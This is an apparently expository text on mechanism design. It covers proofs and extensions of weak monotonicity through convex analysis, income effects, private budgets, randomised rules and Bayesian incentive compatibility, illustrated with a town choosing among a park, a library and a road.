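A price list determines an honest agent's utility at each valuation. The shape of this utility function leads to another proof of weak monotonicity. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) builds a general theory of honest reporting on this proof.

Take any report that gets Ann the park. Her utility from sending it is her true value for the park minus 5. As a function of her three values, this rises one for one with her value for the park and does not depend on the other two. Mathematicians call a function of this kind, a linear function plus a constant, affine. The reports that lead to the library and the road give two more affine functions. An honest agent in a truthful mechanism always gets the largest of these utilities, since otherwise some lie would pay. If U(v) is Ann's utility from honesty when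 her valuation is v, then

U(v) = max{v(park) − 5, v(library), v(road) − 1}.

A function is convex if a straight line between two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Take two valuations v and u, and let m = (1 − t)v + tu be the valuation a fraction t of the way from v to u. Convexity means that

U(m) ≤ (1 − t)U(v) + tU(u).

A maximum of affine functions always has this property. At m, each affine function equals the weighted average of its values at v and u, with weights 1 − t and t. Those two values are at most U(v) and U(u), so the affine function is at most (1 − t)U(v) + tU(u) at m. This bound holds for every affine function, so it also holds for the maximum of their values at m, which is U(m).

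If Ann values the park by x more than the library and the road by y more than the library, her utility U is v(library) plus the largest of x − 5, 0 and y − 1. Plotted over the (x, y) plane, this largest value has three flat pieces, one for each project, and the creases between them lie along the boundaries of the projects' regions.

On a flat piece, U has a gradient, the list of rates at which it rises as each value rises. Where the town builds the library, the gradient is (0, 1, 0), because only the library's value affects Ann's utility there. At a crease the rates are not unique, so convex analysis uses a broader term. A subgradient of U at v is a list of slopes d for which

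U(u) ≥ U(v) + d · (u − v)

at every valuation u. The dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up, as before. On the right is an affine function that touches U at v and never rises above it.

The choice rule always gives a subgradient of U. For the choice a, written as a list with a single 1, d · (u − v) is just u(a) − v(a). An agent with valuation u who reports v gets a utility of u(a) − p(v, w). Since U(v) = v(a) − p(v, w), this is the same as U(v) + u(a) − v(a). Honesty must be at least as good, so

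U(u) ≥ U(v) + u(a) − v(a),

which is the inequality that defines a subgradient.

Subgradients of a convex function are monotone, and the proof takes one more step. Exchanging the roles of the two valuations gives U(v) ≥ U(u) + v(b) − u(b). Together, the two inequalities say that

u(a) − v(a) ≤ U(u) − U(v) ≤ u(b) − v(b).

This gives weak monotonicity in its original form, which says that the new alternative gains at least as much value as the old one. The two-constraint proof bounds the change in payment by two value differences, whereas this argument bounds the change in utility by two gains in value. When Ann's values change from 6, 3 and 0 to 10, 4 and 0, her utility rises by 2, from 3 to 5, which is between the library's gain of 1 and the park's gain of 4. Under the rule that violates the condition, a change from 6, 3 and 0 to 6, 5 and 0 would have to raise her utility by at least 2 and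 at most 0. Myerson's inequalities for the sale of a single object have the same structure, with the probability of winning in place of the chosen alternative.

So far, the algebra mostly restates the original two constraints. Convexity becomes useful when we look at the valuations between v and u, because the slope of a convex function never falls along a straight line. Suppose that Ann's values move steadily from 6, 3 and 0 to 10, 4 and 0 as t runs from 0 to 1. Her utility from the library is 3 + t, and her utility from the park is 1 + 4t. The town builds the library until t reaches 2/3 and the park after that, so the slope of U rises from 1 to 4. On the way from 6, 3 and 0 to 6, 5 and 0, the rule that violates the condition would give U a slope of 2 at the start and 0 at the end, which is impossible for a convex function.

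The slopes also let us calculate payments from the choice rule. In the example, Ann's utility rises at a rate of 1 for the first two thirds of the way and at a rate of 4 for the last third, for a total increase of 2/3 + 4/3 = 2. She pays nothing for the library, so her utility starts at 3 and reaches 3 + 2 = 5 when her values are 10, 4 and 0. The park is then worth 10 to her, so it must cost her 10 − 5 = 5.

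Ashlagi and colleagues give the general formula, an integral of the slopes along the line, which holds when the domain contains every valuation on that line. Nisan shows that in a connected domain, the choice rule determines each agent's payments up to an amount that depends only on the others' reports.

This approach also fully characterises truthful mechanisms. According to Frongillo and Kash, a mechanism is truthful exactly when the agent's utility from honest reporting is given by a convex function that has the choice rule as a subgradient. Such a function G is sufficient because the mechanism can charge v(a) − G(v) to an agent who reports v and gets a. An honest agent then has utility G(v). If the agent instead reports u and gets b, it pays u(b) − G(u) and has utility G(u) + v(b) − u(b), which is at most G(v) by the subgradient inequality.

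Their theorem even covers settings in which nobody chooses among alternatives. Suppose an organiser pays a weather forecaster according to the forecast and the weather that follows. For any given forecast, the expected pay is an affine function of the forecaster's believed probabilities. If honest forecasting always maximises expected pay, an honest forecaster's expected pay is the maximum of these affine functions, so it is convex in those probabilities.

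### Assumptions behind the proofs

The proofs need both v and u to belong to the agent's domain, because truthfulness doesn't constrain valuations that the agent can't have. They need nothing else from the domain, which may have gaps or even consist of two isolated valuations. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove necessity before they make any assumption about the domain's shape, and use such assumptions only when they study whether weak monotonicity is sufficient. The taxation principle also holds for every domain, as *Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation* points out.

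Convexity concerns the valuations between v and u, but the proof still works when some of these are missing from the domain, because Frongillo and Kash extend U to them. At each missing valuation, they set U to the highest utility that any report in the domain would give. (With infinitely many reports there may be no highest utility, so they take the smallest number that none of the utilities exceeds.) Suppose that Ann's only possible valuations are 6, 3, 0 and 10, 4, 0. At the valuation halfway between them, 8, 3.5, 0, the park would give her 8 − 5 = 3 and the library 3.5, so U is 3.5. This satisfies convexity, which requires U to be at most 4 there, the average of her utilities at her two possible valuations.

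The number of alternatives does not matter either. The two-constraint proof and the price-list proof involve only a and b, so they hold even with infinitely many other alternatives, as when a mechanism divides a supply of water among farmers. The convexity proof still works because the value of one fixed alternative is always a linear function of the valuation, even when preferences are complicated. For example, a bidder may value a pair of shoes at 50 and each shoe alone at nothing, but the value of the pair is still a single entry in the bidder's list.

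None of the proofs requires the choice or the payment to change smoothly with the report. In the town example, a tiny change in Ann's values can switch the choice from the library to the park and raise her payment from 0 to 5.

The agents also need not be willing to take part. If the town added a flat charge of 100 to Ann's payment, she would be worse off than if she could stay out of the mechanism. But the charge would lower her utility from every report by the same amount, so reporting truthfully would still be her best option and the rule would still be weakly monotone. For the same reason, the payments need not cover the cost of the project.

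Each of these proofs requires that the agent not gain from two particular lies while the others' reports stay at w. The agent's strategy in the original procedure therefore need not be dominant. It can instead be part of an ex-post equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is best whatever valuations the others have, provided that the others follow their own strategies. Nisan shows that any choice rule with such an equilibrium also has a truthful direct mechanism, so the rule must be weakly monotone. If honesty is best only on average, given an agent's beliefs about the others, the proofs no longer apply at each w.

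The proofs require quasi-linear utility. The payment difference appears in both constraints, once for an agent with valuation v and once for an agent with valuation u, and it cancels only because money counts the same for both. Suppose instead that a payment reduced Ann's utility by only a quarter of its amount when her values were 6, 5 and 0, but by the full amount when they were 6, 3 and 0. The town could then use the rule that violates weak monotonicity and charge her 4 for the park and nothing for the library. With values of 6, 3 and 0, she would prefer the library, which would give her 3, to the park, which would give her 6 − 4 = 2. With values of 6, 5 and 0, the park would give her 6 − 1 = 5, the same as the library, so she would have no reason to lie.

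## When do the preference version and the value version say the same thing?

Weak monotonicity compares values, but someone can choose between the park at a price of 5 and the library for free without putting a value on either. A preference version of the condition covers such choices by comparing pairs, each made up of an alternative and a payment. The two versions are equivalent if utility is quasi-linear. They can differ if the extra amount someone would pay for one alternative over another depends on how much they are already paying.

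### Weak monotonicity without values

In *Mechanism design without quasilinearity*, Kazumura, Mishra and Serizawa (2020) describe each agent by a preference over pairs of an alternative and a payment. They assume that agents prefer to pay less for the same alternative, that preferences vary continuously with payments, and that some payment, possibly negative, can always compensate an agent for getting one alternative instead of another. Quasi-linear preferences meet these assumptions, and so do many others.

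Under these assumptions, we can define willingness to pay without using values. For someone with preference R, W(a; b, q) is the payment at which having a is exactly as good as having b at payment q. There is only one such payment, because a would be better at any lower payment and worse at any higher one. If Ann has quasi-linear utility and values the park at 6 and the library at 3, then W(park; library, 0) is 3 and W(park; library, 5) is 8.

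Now hold the other agents' reports fixed. Suppose that a mechanism chooses a when the agent has preference R, and b at payment p′ when the agent has preference R′. Write W′ for willingness to pay under R′. Kazumura and colleagues call the mechanism monotone if, for every such pair of preferences,

W(a; b, p′) ≥ W′(a; b, p′).

Consider two types, one that gets a and one that gets b. If both start from b at the payment the mechanism charges for it, the type that gets a must be willing to pay at least as much for a as the type that gets b.

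Every truthful mechanism satisfies this condition. Let p be the payment for a under R. An agent with preference R must not gain by reporting R′, so a at p is at least as good as b at p′. This means that p is at most W(a; b, p′). An agent with preference R′ must not gain by reporting R, so a at p is no better than b at p′. This means that p is at least W′(a; b, p′). Therefore

W′(a; b, p′) ≤ p ≤ W(a; b, p′).

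As in the two-constraint proof for quasi-linear utility, a payment lies between two quantities that depend only on preferences. But this proof never adds or subtracts utilities, so the two types may value money differently.

The preference version also explains how the town could truthfully switch Ann from the library to the park when her value for the library rose from 3 to 5 and money came to count only a quarter as much for her. Her values for the park and the third alternative stayed at 6 and 0. The value inequality fails because the park was worth 3 more to her than the library before the change and only 1 more after it. The preference version holds because the most she would pay for the park when the library is free rose from 3 to 4.

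The problem here is the units. If Ann gives money so little weight, 6 and 5 are not amounts of money. Her values in money are 24, 20 and 0. With these numbers the value inequality holds too, because her value for the park has risen by 18 and her value for the library by 17. Changing the units cannot remove a true income effect, where the weight on money changes with the payment.

### Why the versions agree under quasi-linear utility

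Suppose that R and R′ are quasi-linear, with valuations v and u. The payment that makes a exactly as good as b at p′ satisfies v(a) − W = v(b) − p′. The same holds for R′ with u in place of v, so

W(a; b, p′) = v(a) − v(b) + p′ and

W′(a; b, p′) = u(a) − u(b) + p′.

When we compare the two, p′ cancels. This leaves v(a) − v(b) ≥ u(a) − u(b), or equivalently

u(b) − u(a) ≥ v(b) − v(a),

which is the condition that Bikhchandani and colleagues state in terms of values. Each step also works in reverse. With quasi-linear preferences, then, a mechanism is monotone exactly when its choice rule is weakly monotone, whatever the mechanism charges.

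We can also state the preference version for all payments at once. Suppose the choice moves from a to b when the agent's valuation changes from v to u. The condition is then that whenever an agent with valuation v would accept b at payment q in place of a at payment p, an agent with valuation u would accept it too. In symbols, for all p and q,

if v(b) − q ≥ v(a) − p, then u(b) − q ≥ u(a) − p.

Only the price gap d = q − p matters here, so the condition is that v(b) − v(a) ≥ d implies u(b) − u(a) ≥ d, for every d. If the value inequality holds and v(b) − v(a) ≥ d, then u(b) − u(a) ≥ v(b) − v(a) ≥ d. Conversely, let d be v(b) − v(a), the largest gap that an agent with valuation v would accept. The implication then gives u(b) − u(a) ≥ v(b) − v(a), which is the value inequality. For example, suppose Ann's value for the park rises from 6 to 10 and her value for the library rises from 3 to 4.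 The largest extra charge she would accept for the park rises from 3 to 6, so she still accepts every gap she accepted before.

*(Strong) Implementability with Transfer* (Tian and Hu, 2024) states an equivalent implication for general preferences, using utility levels instead of payments. If one type weakly prefers posing as another to being honest, the other type must weakly prefer being honest to posing as the first. This must hold whatever utility each type gets from honesty, so no payments could make both types want to pose as each other.

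Without quasi-linear utility, the version for all payments is stronger than the condition of Kazumura and colleagues. It requires W(a; b, q) ≥ W′(a; b, q) at every payment q, while truthfulness implies this only at the payment the mechanism charges for b. With quasi-linear utility, changing q moves both sides equally, so checking one payment is enough.

### How income effects separate the two versions

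Suppose the town chooses only between the park and the library, and Ann has one of two preferences. With a constant premium, she would always pay 4 more for the park than for the library. With a falling premium, she has 10 to spend, and her utility is the money she has left, doubled if the town builds the park. If the library costs her q, she likes the park equally well when it costs her x, where 2(10 − x) = 10 − q, so x = 5 + q/2.

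| Price of the library | Most she would pay for the park: constant premium | Most she would pay for the park: falling premium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 9 | 7.5 |

The Ann with the falling premium would pay more for the park than the Ann with the constant premium when the library is free, but less when the library costs 5, because she then has less money left and the park's extra benefit is worth less to her. The richer people are, the more extra they will pay for an alternative they prefer, a pattern Kazumura and colleagues call a positive income effect.

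The town can now implement two opposite choice rules. Suppose it wants to build the park if Ann's premium is falling and the library if it is constant. It can offer her the library for free and the park for 4.5. If her premium is falling, she takes the park, since she would pay up to 5 for it. If it is constant, she takes the library, since she would pay only 4 for the park. To implement the opposite rule, the town can charge 5 for the library and 8 for the park. Ann then takes the park only if her premium is constant. Both mechanisms are truthful because she always gets the project she prefers at the posted prices.

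Under quasi-linear utility, this could happen only if the difference in value between the park and the library were exactly the same for both types. If the differences were unequal, one of the two rules would violate weak monotonicity, and no payments could make it truthful. With income effects, the rule alone no longer determines whether the condition holds. The preference version applies to the whole mechanism because the payments determine where to measure willingness to pay.

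A flat charge can also make a truthful mechanism untruthful. If the town adds 5 to both prices in the first mechanism, the library costs 5 and the park 9.5. The Ann with the falling premium would then pay at most 7.5 for the park, so she would lie to get the library. Kazumura and colleagues prove more generally that if the domain contains enough different preferences, each implementable choice rule has exactly one payment rule that makes it truthful. For any two different price lists, the domain contains someone who would choose an alternative from one list but not from the other, so the two lists cannot support the same rule.

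### Posted prices and rich domains

Kazumura and colleagues keep only one part of the taxation principle, the requirement that each alternative have a single price, which they call the posted-price property. They drop the requirement that each agent get the best item on the price list. Their main theorem is that on a rich enough domain, a mechanism is truthful exactly when it is monotone and has the posted-price property. Both conditions are necessary on every domain, but the domain must be rich enough for them to be sufficient.

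The purely quasi-linear domain isn't rich in their sense, and there the converse fails. When Ben reports 0, 5 and 4, a truthful mechanism that maximises total value must charge Ann 5 more for the park than for the library. Suppose the town keeps the choice rule but charges 7 for the park and nothing for the library. The mechanism still has posted prices and is still monotone, because payments cancel from the condition. But if Ann values the park at 9 and the library at 3, the town builds the park and her utility is 2, whereas she could have lied to get the library and a utility of 3.

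On a rich domain, monotonicity can detect the wrong price. Suppose that the town chooses between the two projects and that Ann gets the park if she would pay more than 5 for it when the library is free. Consider two preferences just on either side of this boundary, each with a small income effect:

| Most she would pay for the park when the library is free | Most she would pay for the library when the park costs 7 | The town builds |
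|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | 2.2 | park |
| 4.9 | 2.15 | library |

Compared with a free library, the Ann who gets the park is willing to pay more for the park than the other Ann is, as monotonicity requires. Compared with the park at 7, the Ann who gets the library should be willing to pay at least as much for the library as the other Ann, but she would pay only 2.15 and the other would pay 2.2. The mechanism therefore isn't monotone. Without income effects, the entries in the second column would be 1.9 and 2.1, and there would be no violation.

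The proof of the theorem for two alternatives constructs such a pair whenever the mechanism's prices would lead someone to lie. The construction works because the boundary and the posted prices lie at different payment levels, and the order of two preferences can reverse between those levels. If the park had its correct price of 5, both measurements would concern the same choice, between a free library and the park at 5, so the order could not reverse.

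A rich domain contains these pairs by definition. The definition compares two lists of payments, each with one payment per alternative, where every payment is higher on the second list. If the price gaps between alternatives are nearly the same on both lists, the domain must contain someone who is indifferent among all the offers on the first list and among all the offers on the second. The allowed difference between the gaps can be arbitrarily small but must be positive. If everyone agrees that one alternative is better than another, the gap between those two must shrink as payments rise.

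The quasi-linear domain is not rich because the gaps would have to be exactly equal. But the set of all quasi-linear preferences becomes rich if we add preferences with arbitrarily small income effects of the right kind. A rich domain also need not be large. For the sale of a single object, Kazumura and colleagues set the utility from winning at price p to w·e^(−θp) − p, where the positive numbers w and θ vary enough to make the domain rich.

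They also show that positive income effects alone may not be enough. Suppose every preference with a positive income effect is possible and people may disagree about which project is better. Ann would pay 5 for the park or 2 for the library. The town builds the library if she would prefer it with both projects priced at 2, and the park otherwise. If she is willing to pay at most 3 for the park when the library costs 2, she gets the park at 5 and would gain by lying to get the library at 2.

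Yet this mechanism passes both tests. Someone whose preference has a positive income effect never favours the park at one common price and the library at another. When the alternative is the library at 2, everyone who gets the park would pay at least 2 for it, and everyone who gets the library would pay less than 2 for the park. When the alternative is the park at 5, everyone who gets the library would pay at least 5 for it, and everyone who gets the park would pay at most 5 for the library. If the domain also included people whose favourite project changes with the price level, some of them would produce a violation, and the theorem would apply again.

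The theorem starts from a complete mechanism, so it can't replace weak monotonicity as a test of a choice rule whose payments are unknown. Kazumura and colleagues note that such a test is difficult without quasi-linear utility, because one cannot separate the alternative's effect on utility from the payment's.

### Testing a choice rule without its payments

For quasi-linear utility, Rochet's cyclic monotonicity gives a complete test of a choice rule. *Optimal Transport in Economics* (2026) explains that the test needs no payments because they cancel when we add up the truthfulness constraints around a cycle of types. Kos and Messner (2013), in *Incentive compatibility in non-quasilinear environments*, extended the cyclic condition to other preferences. Their version is necessary for truthfulness but, as Kazumura and colleagues report, not sufficient.

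Tian and Hu found a cyclic condition that is both necessary and sufficient. Earlier versions added up differences in utility, which works only if an extra dollar always adds the same utility. Tian and Hu instead follow the payments from one type to the next. The two-project town illustrates this with the rule that builds the park if Ann's premium is falling and the library if it is constant.

Start by charging q for the library. The Ann with the falling premium gets the park and can pay at most 5 + q/2 for it, or she would pose as the other type to get the library. Now return to the Ann with the constant premium. She must not prefer the park at 5 + q/2 to the library at q, so

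q + 4 ≤ 5 + q/2,

which holds only if q is at most 2. The rule is therefore implementable, but only if the library costs no more than 2.

In a longer chain, each type's payment makes that type indifferent between its own alternative and the previous type's offer. The starting type must not prefer any of the resulting offers to its own. Tian and Hu call a choice rule cyclically monotone if, for some starting type and payment, this holds along every finite chain. They prove that a rule is implementable exactly when it is cyclically monotone. The result requires that people dislike paying and that payments can compensate for any change of alternative, but it does not require a rich domain.

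To prove that the condition is sufficient, they charge each type the greatest lower bound of the payments produced by all chains from the starting type to that type. The cyclic condition guarantees that this bound exists. If a type could gain by posing as another, one could take a chain that ends at the other type, extend it by one step to the first type, and reach a payment below the first type's bound. This is impossible, so no type can gain by lying.

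A rule is strongly implementable if we can fix any one type's payment at any amount and still find suitable payments for the other types. Nöldeke and Samuelson (2018) introduced the distinction between implementable and strongly implementable rules in *The Implementation Duality*. The rule in the example is implementable but not strongly implementable, because no suitable payments exist when the library costs more than 2. With quasi-linear utility the two properties are equivalent, since adding the same amount to every payment changes nobody's choice. Tian and Hu prove that a rule is strongly implementable exactly when their cyclic condition holds for every starting type and payment.

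The test can also leave out payments when there are income effects. Suppose the types and the alternatives can each be ordered so that whenever a lower type would accept a higher alternative at some pair of prices, a higher type would strictly prefer it at those prices. Tian and Hu call this strict single crossing. This is a slightly stronger form of the implication for all payments, applied to the domain rather than to a choice rule. They prove that, under this assumption, a rule is implementable exactly when a higher type never gets a lower alternative.

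For example, suppose Ann has 10 to spend and the park multiplies the money she has left by a factor m greater than 1, which only she knows. If the library costs q, she would pay up to 10 − (10 − q)/m for the park. This amount rises with m whenever q is below 10. When the library is free, she would pay up to 5 if m = 2 and up to 8 if m = 5. When the library costs 5, these amounts are 7.5 and 9. A rule that builds the park only when m is above some cutoff is implementable, but a rule that switches from the park to the library as m rises is not. Including the Ann with the constant premium would break this order, because her rank among the other possible Anns changes with the price of the library.

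The value and preference versions of weak monotonicity can therefore lead to the same kind of test without quasi-linear utility, provided that the payment level never changes which type would pay more. *Optimal Strategy-proof Mechanisms on Single-crossing Domains* (2024) derives an order of this kind from the preferences. But strict single crossing suits problems where one ranking covers all the types. In the town with three projects, one type of Ann may care more about the park and another more about the road, so there may be no single ranking that fits both.

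### Private budgets

A limit on what people can pay affects choices more abruptly than an income effect does. Mu'alem (2014), in *Monotonicity, Revenue Equivalence and Budgets*, studies agents whose utility is quasi-linear for payments up to a budget that only they know, and minus infinity for payments above it. Such preferences fall outside the models of Kazumura and colleagues and of Tian and Hu, because there may be no affordable payment that makes one alternative exactly as good as another with a given payment.

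With private budgets, a truthful mechanism can violate the value version. Suppose the park costs 5 and the library is free. If Ann values the park 6 more than the library and can pay 5, she gets the park. If she values it 10 more but can pay only 1, she gets the library. She has no reason to lie in either case, even if she can claim any budget, because claiming to have 5 would not help her pay it. Yet when her type changes from the second to the first, the choice moves from the library to the park even though she now values the park only 6 more than the library, down from 10.

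The two-constraint proof fails because one of the lies is unaffordable, so the mechanism doesn't need to deter it. The preference version still holds if W is the most a person is willing and able to pay. The Ann who gets the park could pay up to 5 for it, and the other Ann could pay only 1. The proof is the same as before. A type that gets the park must be willing and able to pay its price, and a type that gets the library would have taken the park if the park's price were below her W.

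The shortcut for testing a pair of alternatives, a and b, adds the smallest lead of each over the other and rejects the rule if the sum is negative. Mu'alem adjusts this test for budgets. A report that leads to a counts towards a's smallest lead over b only if its budget is at least the smallest budget among reports that lead to b. Each lead is also capped, in a's case at the lowest value for a or the lowest budget among reports that lead to a, whichever is lower, because the mechanism may not charge anyone more than their value or their budget.

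In the example, the park's smallest lead is 6, and the cap reduces it to 5. The library's lead is −10, but it doesn't count because nobody who gets the library has a budget of 5. Only the library's cap remains, and a cap is never negative, so the rule passes. Without the budget adjustment, the rule would fail. Mu'alem proves that in every truthful mechanism, the adjusted terms must also sum to at least zero around longer cycles of alternatives. The mechanism must also never pay people to take part.

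This condition is also sufficient if nobody can overstate their budget. Otherwise it may not be, as another of Mu'alem's examples shows. An agent values a and b at either 20 and 10 or 11 and 0, and has a budget of 10 or 20. The rule chooses a for the larger budget and b for the smaller one. If the agent can't overstate the budget, the mechanism can charge 10 for a and nothing for b.

If the agent can claim any budget, no payments ensure truthful reporting. Someone who values b at 0 may get it, so b must be free. Then a can cost at most 10, because otherwise an agent with values of 20 for a and 10 for b and a budget of 20 would prefer b. But at that price, an agent with values of 11 and 0 and a budget of 10 can afford a, and would gain at least 1 by claiming a budget of 20. Mu'alem notes that in several settings, a small random change to the payments can make such false claims unprofitable.

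When the organiser knows each agent's budget, the value version is necessary again. A truthful mechanism never charges an agent more than that known budget, so the agent could afford the result of any lie, and both constraints in the original proof apply. But weak monotonicity does not account for the budget's limit on prices. Suppose the town maximises total value and Ann's known budget is 4. If Ann can have any nonnegative values and Ben reports 0, 5 and 4, the park must cost her 5 more than the library. The library's price cannot be negative, so the park would cost at least 5, which is more than her budget. The choice rule is therefore weakly monotone, but no payments within her budget make it truthful.

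## Does it stay necessary with random rules, beliefs or interdependent values?

The proofs so far assumed that the rule picks one alternative with certainty, that agents know their own values, and that honesty is best whatever the others report. If we relax one of these assumptions, we can usually still add the constraints that rule out two opposite lies and get an inequality, but it restricts a different quantity. The main exception is a mechanism that relies on agents' beliefs when an agent's own type gives information about the other agents' types. The payments then no longer cancel, and the inequality can fail.

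### Random rules

Suppose that the rule may toss coins, so that f(v) is a list of probabilities, one for each alternative. We also need an assumption about how agents judge lotteries, and the usual one is that they maximise expected value minus expected payment. If Ann values the park at 6 and the library at 3, an even chance of each is worth 4.5 to her. An agent with valuation v who reports u then gets an expected value of v · f(u), with the dot used as before. With the others' reports fixed and p standing for the expected payment, truthfulness requires

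v · f(v) − p(v) ≥ v · f(u) − p(u) and

u · f(u) − p(u) ≥ u · f(v) − p(v).

When we add the two inequalities, the payments cancel and the rest rearranges to

(f(u) − f(v)) · (u − v) ≥ 0.

Ashlagi and colleagues state the condition in this general form. If the rule never randomises, each list contains a single 1 and the inequality becomes ordinary weak monotonicity. A rule that satisfies the condition may still have no payments that make it truthful.

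Suppose that Ann's values for the park, the library and the road change from 6, 3 and 0 to 10, 4 and 0, and that the park's chance rises from 20% to 70% while the library's falls by the same amount. Multiplying each change in chance by the change in value and adding the results gives 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, so the condition holds. If her values change to 6, 5 and 0 instead, moving even 10 percentage points from the library to the park violates it, because 0.1 × 0 − 0.1 × 2 = −0.2. A certain switch from the library to the park would give −2, so randomising makes the violation smaller but does not remove it.

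*Interdependent Public Projects* (Cohen, Feldman and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two senses in which a random mechanism can be truthful. It is universally truthful if honesty is best for every result of the coin tosses, and truthful in expectation if honesty is best on average over them. Suppose the town tosses a fair coin. On heads it builds the library if Ann reports 6, 3 and 0 and the park if she reports 6, 5 and 0, and on tails it does the reverse. Each project has an even chance after either report, so Ann has no reason to lie if she pays nothing, and the mechanism is truthful in expectation. But the rule for heads violates weak monotonicity, so if Ann saw the coin land on heads before reporting, no payments could keep her honest at both valuations. In a universally truthful mechanism, the rule for each result of the coin must be weakly monotone.

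The assumption that agents maximize expected value matters only for truthfulness in expectation. For an agent who dislikes risk, the harm from a payment depends on which lottery comes with it, so the payments don't cancel, as with income effects. Universal truthfulness does not depend on attitudes to risk, because the agent does at least as well by being honest as by lying, whatever the random draw.

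### Beliefs about the other agents

A mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible if honesty is best on average, given an agent's beliefs about the others' types and provided that the others are honest. Müller, Perea and Wolf (2007), in *Weak monotonicity and Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility*, derive the matching condition by adding the same two constraints after averaging both over the others' types. If agents know their own values, let Q(v) be the list of choice probabilities for a report of v, averaged over w, the others' reports. The condition is

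(Q(u) − Q(v)) · (u − v) ≥ 0.

With a single item, the averaged condition is Myerson's requirement that a bidder's average chance of winning never falls as the bidder's value rises. It is also quicker to test. If Ann and Ben each have four possible valuations, the test takes 6 comparisons per person instead of 24, because each valuation has one list Q instead of a separate choice for each report the other person might make.

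A rule can pass this test and still violate weak monotonicity. Suppose that an agent values an item at 1 or 2, that a rival reports L or H with equal chance, and that the rule is as follows:

| Rival's report | Agent's value is 1 | Agent's value is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| L | wins | loses |
| H | loses | wins |
| Average chance of winning | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If the agent pays the same amount after every report, honesty is optimal, because either report gives an even chance of winning. But when the rival reports L, the agent wins by reporting 1 and loses by reporting 2. An agent with value 2 who knew the rival had reported L would therefore rather report 1, and no payments could prevent this without giving an agent with value 1 a reason to lie.

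Whether payments can make honest reporting optimal here depends on how likely the rival is to report L. If that chance is 60%, the agent wins 60% of the time at value 1 and 40% of the time at value 2. The average chance of winning falls as the value rises, so no payments make the rule Bayesian incentive compatible. If the chance of L is 40%, suitable payments exist, but the agent must pay between 0.2 and 0.4 more on average for reporting 2 than for reporting 1. The organiser therefore has to know the agent's beliefs fairly well. If the rule were weakly monotone at each report of the rival, the organiser would not need this knowledge.

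The proof by Müller and colleagues depends on their assumption that types are independent. The payments cancel only if the expected payment for reporting u is the same whether the agent's true valuation is v or u. Suppose the rival reports L with probability 3/4 when the agent's value is 1, but only 1/4 when it is 2. The organiser wants to give the agent the item only when the value is 1, which violates even the averaged condition. The organiser can make this rule truthful by attaching a bet to the report of 1, in which the agent receives 4 if the rival reports L and pays 4 if the rival reports H. An agent with value 1 expects to gain 2 from the bet and gets an item worth 1. An agent with value 2 would expect to lose 2 on the bet, which offsets the value of the item, and so has no reason to lie.

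Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in the 1980s that a seller who knows how the bidders' values are correlated can typically use such bets to extract everything the bidders would have gained. Yang and Yang consider these mechanisms fragile in *Multidimensional Monotonicity and Economic Applications* (2025). The bets don't work in dominant strategies, because once the rival's report is fixed, a bet is just another payment and cancels like any other.

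### When a dominant-strategy mechanism can replace a Bayesian one

In the example with L and H, the organiser could ignore all reports and give the agent the item with a chance of 1/2. The agent's expected utility would be the same as in the original mechanism at both values, and honesty would be a dominant strategy. Gershkov, Goeree and colleagues prove in *On the Equivalence of Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation* (2013) that, in a large class of settings, every Bayesian mechanism has a dominant-strategy replacement that gives each type of each agent the same expected utility and produces the same expected total surplus. This extends earlier work on single-item auctions by Alejandro Manelli and Daniel Vincent. The result requires that each agent's type be a single number, types be independent, agents know their own values, and utility be linear in the type.

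The replacement generally uses a different choice rule, since payments cannot repair a violation of weak monotonicity. For example, suppose two bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 1. A seller gives the item to the higher bidder unless the values differ by more than 0.5, in which case nobody gets it. Against a rival with value 0.3, a bidder wins with value 0.6 but not with value 0.9. Averaged over the rival's possible values, a bidder's chance of winning equals the bidder's own value up to 0.5 and stays at 0.5 after that, so it never falls as that value rises. The replacement gives each bidder the item with that average chance, whatever the rival reports.

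Gershkov and colleagues find the replacement by minimising a sum of squares. With one item, they choose the rule with the smallest sum of squared chances among all rules with the same average chances of winning. To see why the chosen rule is monotone, suppose that against some rival report the higher of two values had the lower chance of winning. Since the average chance doesn't fall as the value rises, the higher value must have the higher chance against some other report. One could then move a little probability from the lower value to the higher one against the first report, and back against the second. The averages would stay the same, but each pair of chances would move closer together and the sum of squares would fall, so the chosen rule could not have had the smallest sum.

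The equivalence can fail when types are not single numbers. In one of their examples, two bidders compete for two units, and each bidder's marginal values are 1 and 1, 2 and 1, or 5 and 3, with equal probability. The best Bayesian mechanism earns the seller 191/45, or about 4.24, and the best dominant-strategy mechanism earns 190/45. Weak monotonicity accounts for the difference. Against a rival with marginal values of 1 and 1, a bidder in the Bayesian mechanism has a 50% chance of getting both units if they are worth 2 in total to that bidder, and a 45% chance if they are worth 3. In both cases, the bidder otherwise gets nothing. To deter each of these types from reporting the other's values against this rival, the mechanism would have to charge the higher type at least 0.15 less than the lower type, but also at most 0.10 less.

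Recent work shows how far the equivalence reaches. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Wherefore BIC = DIC?*, fixes a finite set of types and a finite set of prizes, meaning the things an alternative can give an agent, and lets everything else vary, including the number of agents and their independent beliefs. A replacement always exists if and only if the value of prize x to type t has the form

M(t)f(x) + m(t) + g(x),

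so that a single number, M(t), captures all the differences between types that matter for incentives. Ann's valuations do not fit this form. When her values for the park, the library and the road change from 6, 3 and 0 to 10, 4 and 0, the park's lead over the library rises by 3 and the road's lead over the library falls by 1. When they change to 6, 5 and 7, the park's lead falls by 2 and the road's lead rises by 5. If one number were enough, the two pairs of changes would be proportional. With at least three types and three prizes, almost all possible values fail the test.

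Whitmeyer's counterexample has two agents with three types each and a Bayesian mechanism whose expected surplus is 2/3. No dominant-strategy mechanism that gives each type the same expected utility as the Bayesian mechanism does has an expected surplus above 5/9. The Bayesian mechanism's choice rule satisfies weak monotonicity and even has payments that make honesty a dominant strategy, so weak monotonicity is not the obstacle. But such payments would give one type an expected utility at least 2/3 higher than another's, compared with 1/3 higher in the Bayesian mechanism. The Bayesian mechanism keeps this gap smaller by charging two types different amounts for the same alternative after the same report from the other agent, which a dominant-strategy mechanism cannot do.

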